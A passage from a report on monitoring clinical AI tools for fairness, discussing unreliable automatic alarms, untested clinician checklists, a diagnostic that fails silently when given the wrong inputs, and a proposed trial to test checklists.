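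Automatic alarms do not remove this difficulty. Roy and colleagues simulated an alarm that sounds when the gap in error rates between insurance groups grows, and found that a threshold tuned on one set of simulated patients did not carry over to others. Researchers also have not settled what a hospital should do when an alarm sounds. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists as unanswered whether and when a change in fairness justifies pausing a model. Pausing could harm the disadvantaged group if the model still serves that group better than doctors do alone.

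### What nobody has tested

Fairness checklists have had very little testing. Chakradeo and colleagues wrote a list of questions for clinicians with the help of three clinicians and three patients, and tried it on two tools, the Danish growth curves and a score for bowel disease in children. Neither tool's developers had defined or evaluated fairness. The questions prompted the clinicians to reflect on the tools' limits, which they found useful. But nobody measured whether the list changed their decisions or benefited any patient.

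The eight steps have the same weakness, in that no hospital has tried the whole sequence. Studies of real data do support parts of it, such as the need to check a label against a second measure of illness. The steps also take time, and a hospital would have to assign someone to do them, since some clinicians told Chakradeo and colleagues that they often had only 10 to 20 minutes per patient, including paperwork.

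A checklist may also give false reassurance. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic to determine whether a gap came from a misleading input or from errors in the outcome label. It was right in all 144 simulated cases when they specified which inputs to examine. When they specified the wrong inputs, it identified none of the 48 cases caused by a misleading input and gave no sign of a problem. A clinical team that asks about the wrong groups, or trusts the wrong label, could similarly complete every step and approve a harmful model.

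Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether a checklist improves a team's judgment. They could give a checklist to some teams but not others, then ask all of them to review a mix of sound models and old models with known faults, such as the one that used health care costs as a measure of illness. They would count the faults each team found and the sound models it rejected. Testing whether the checklist helps patients would take a trial in working hospitals.
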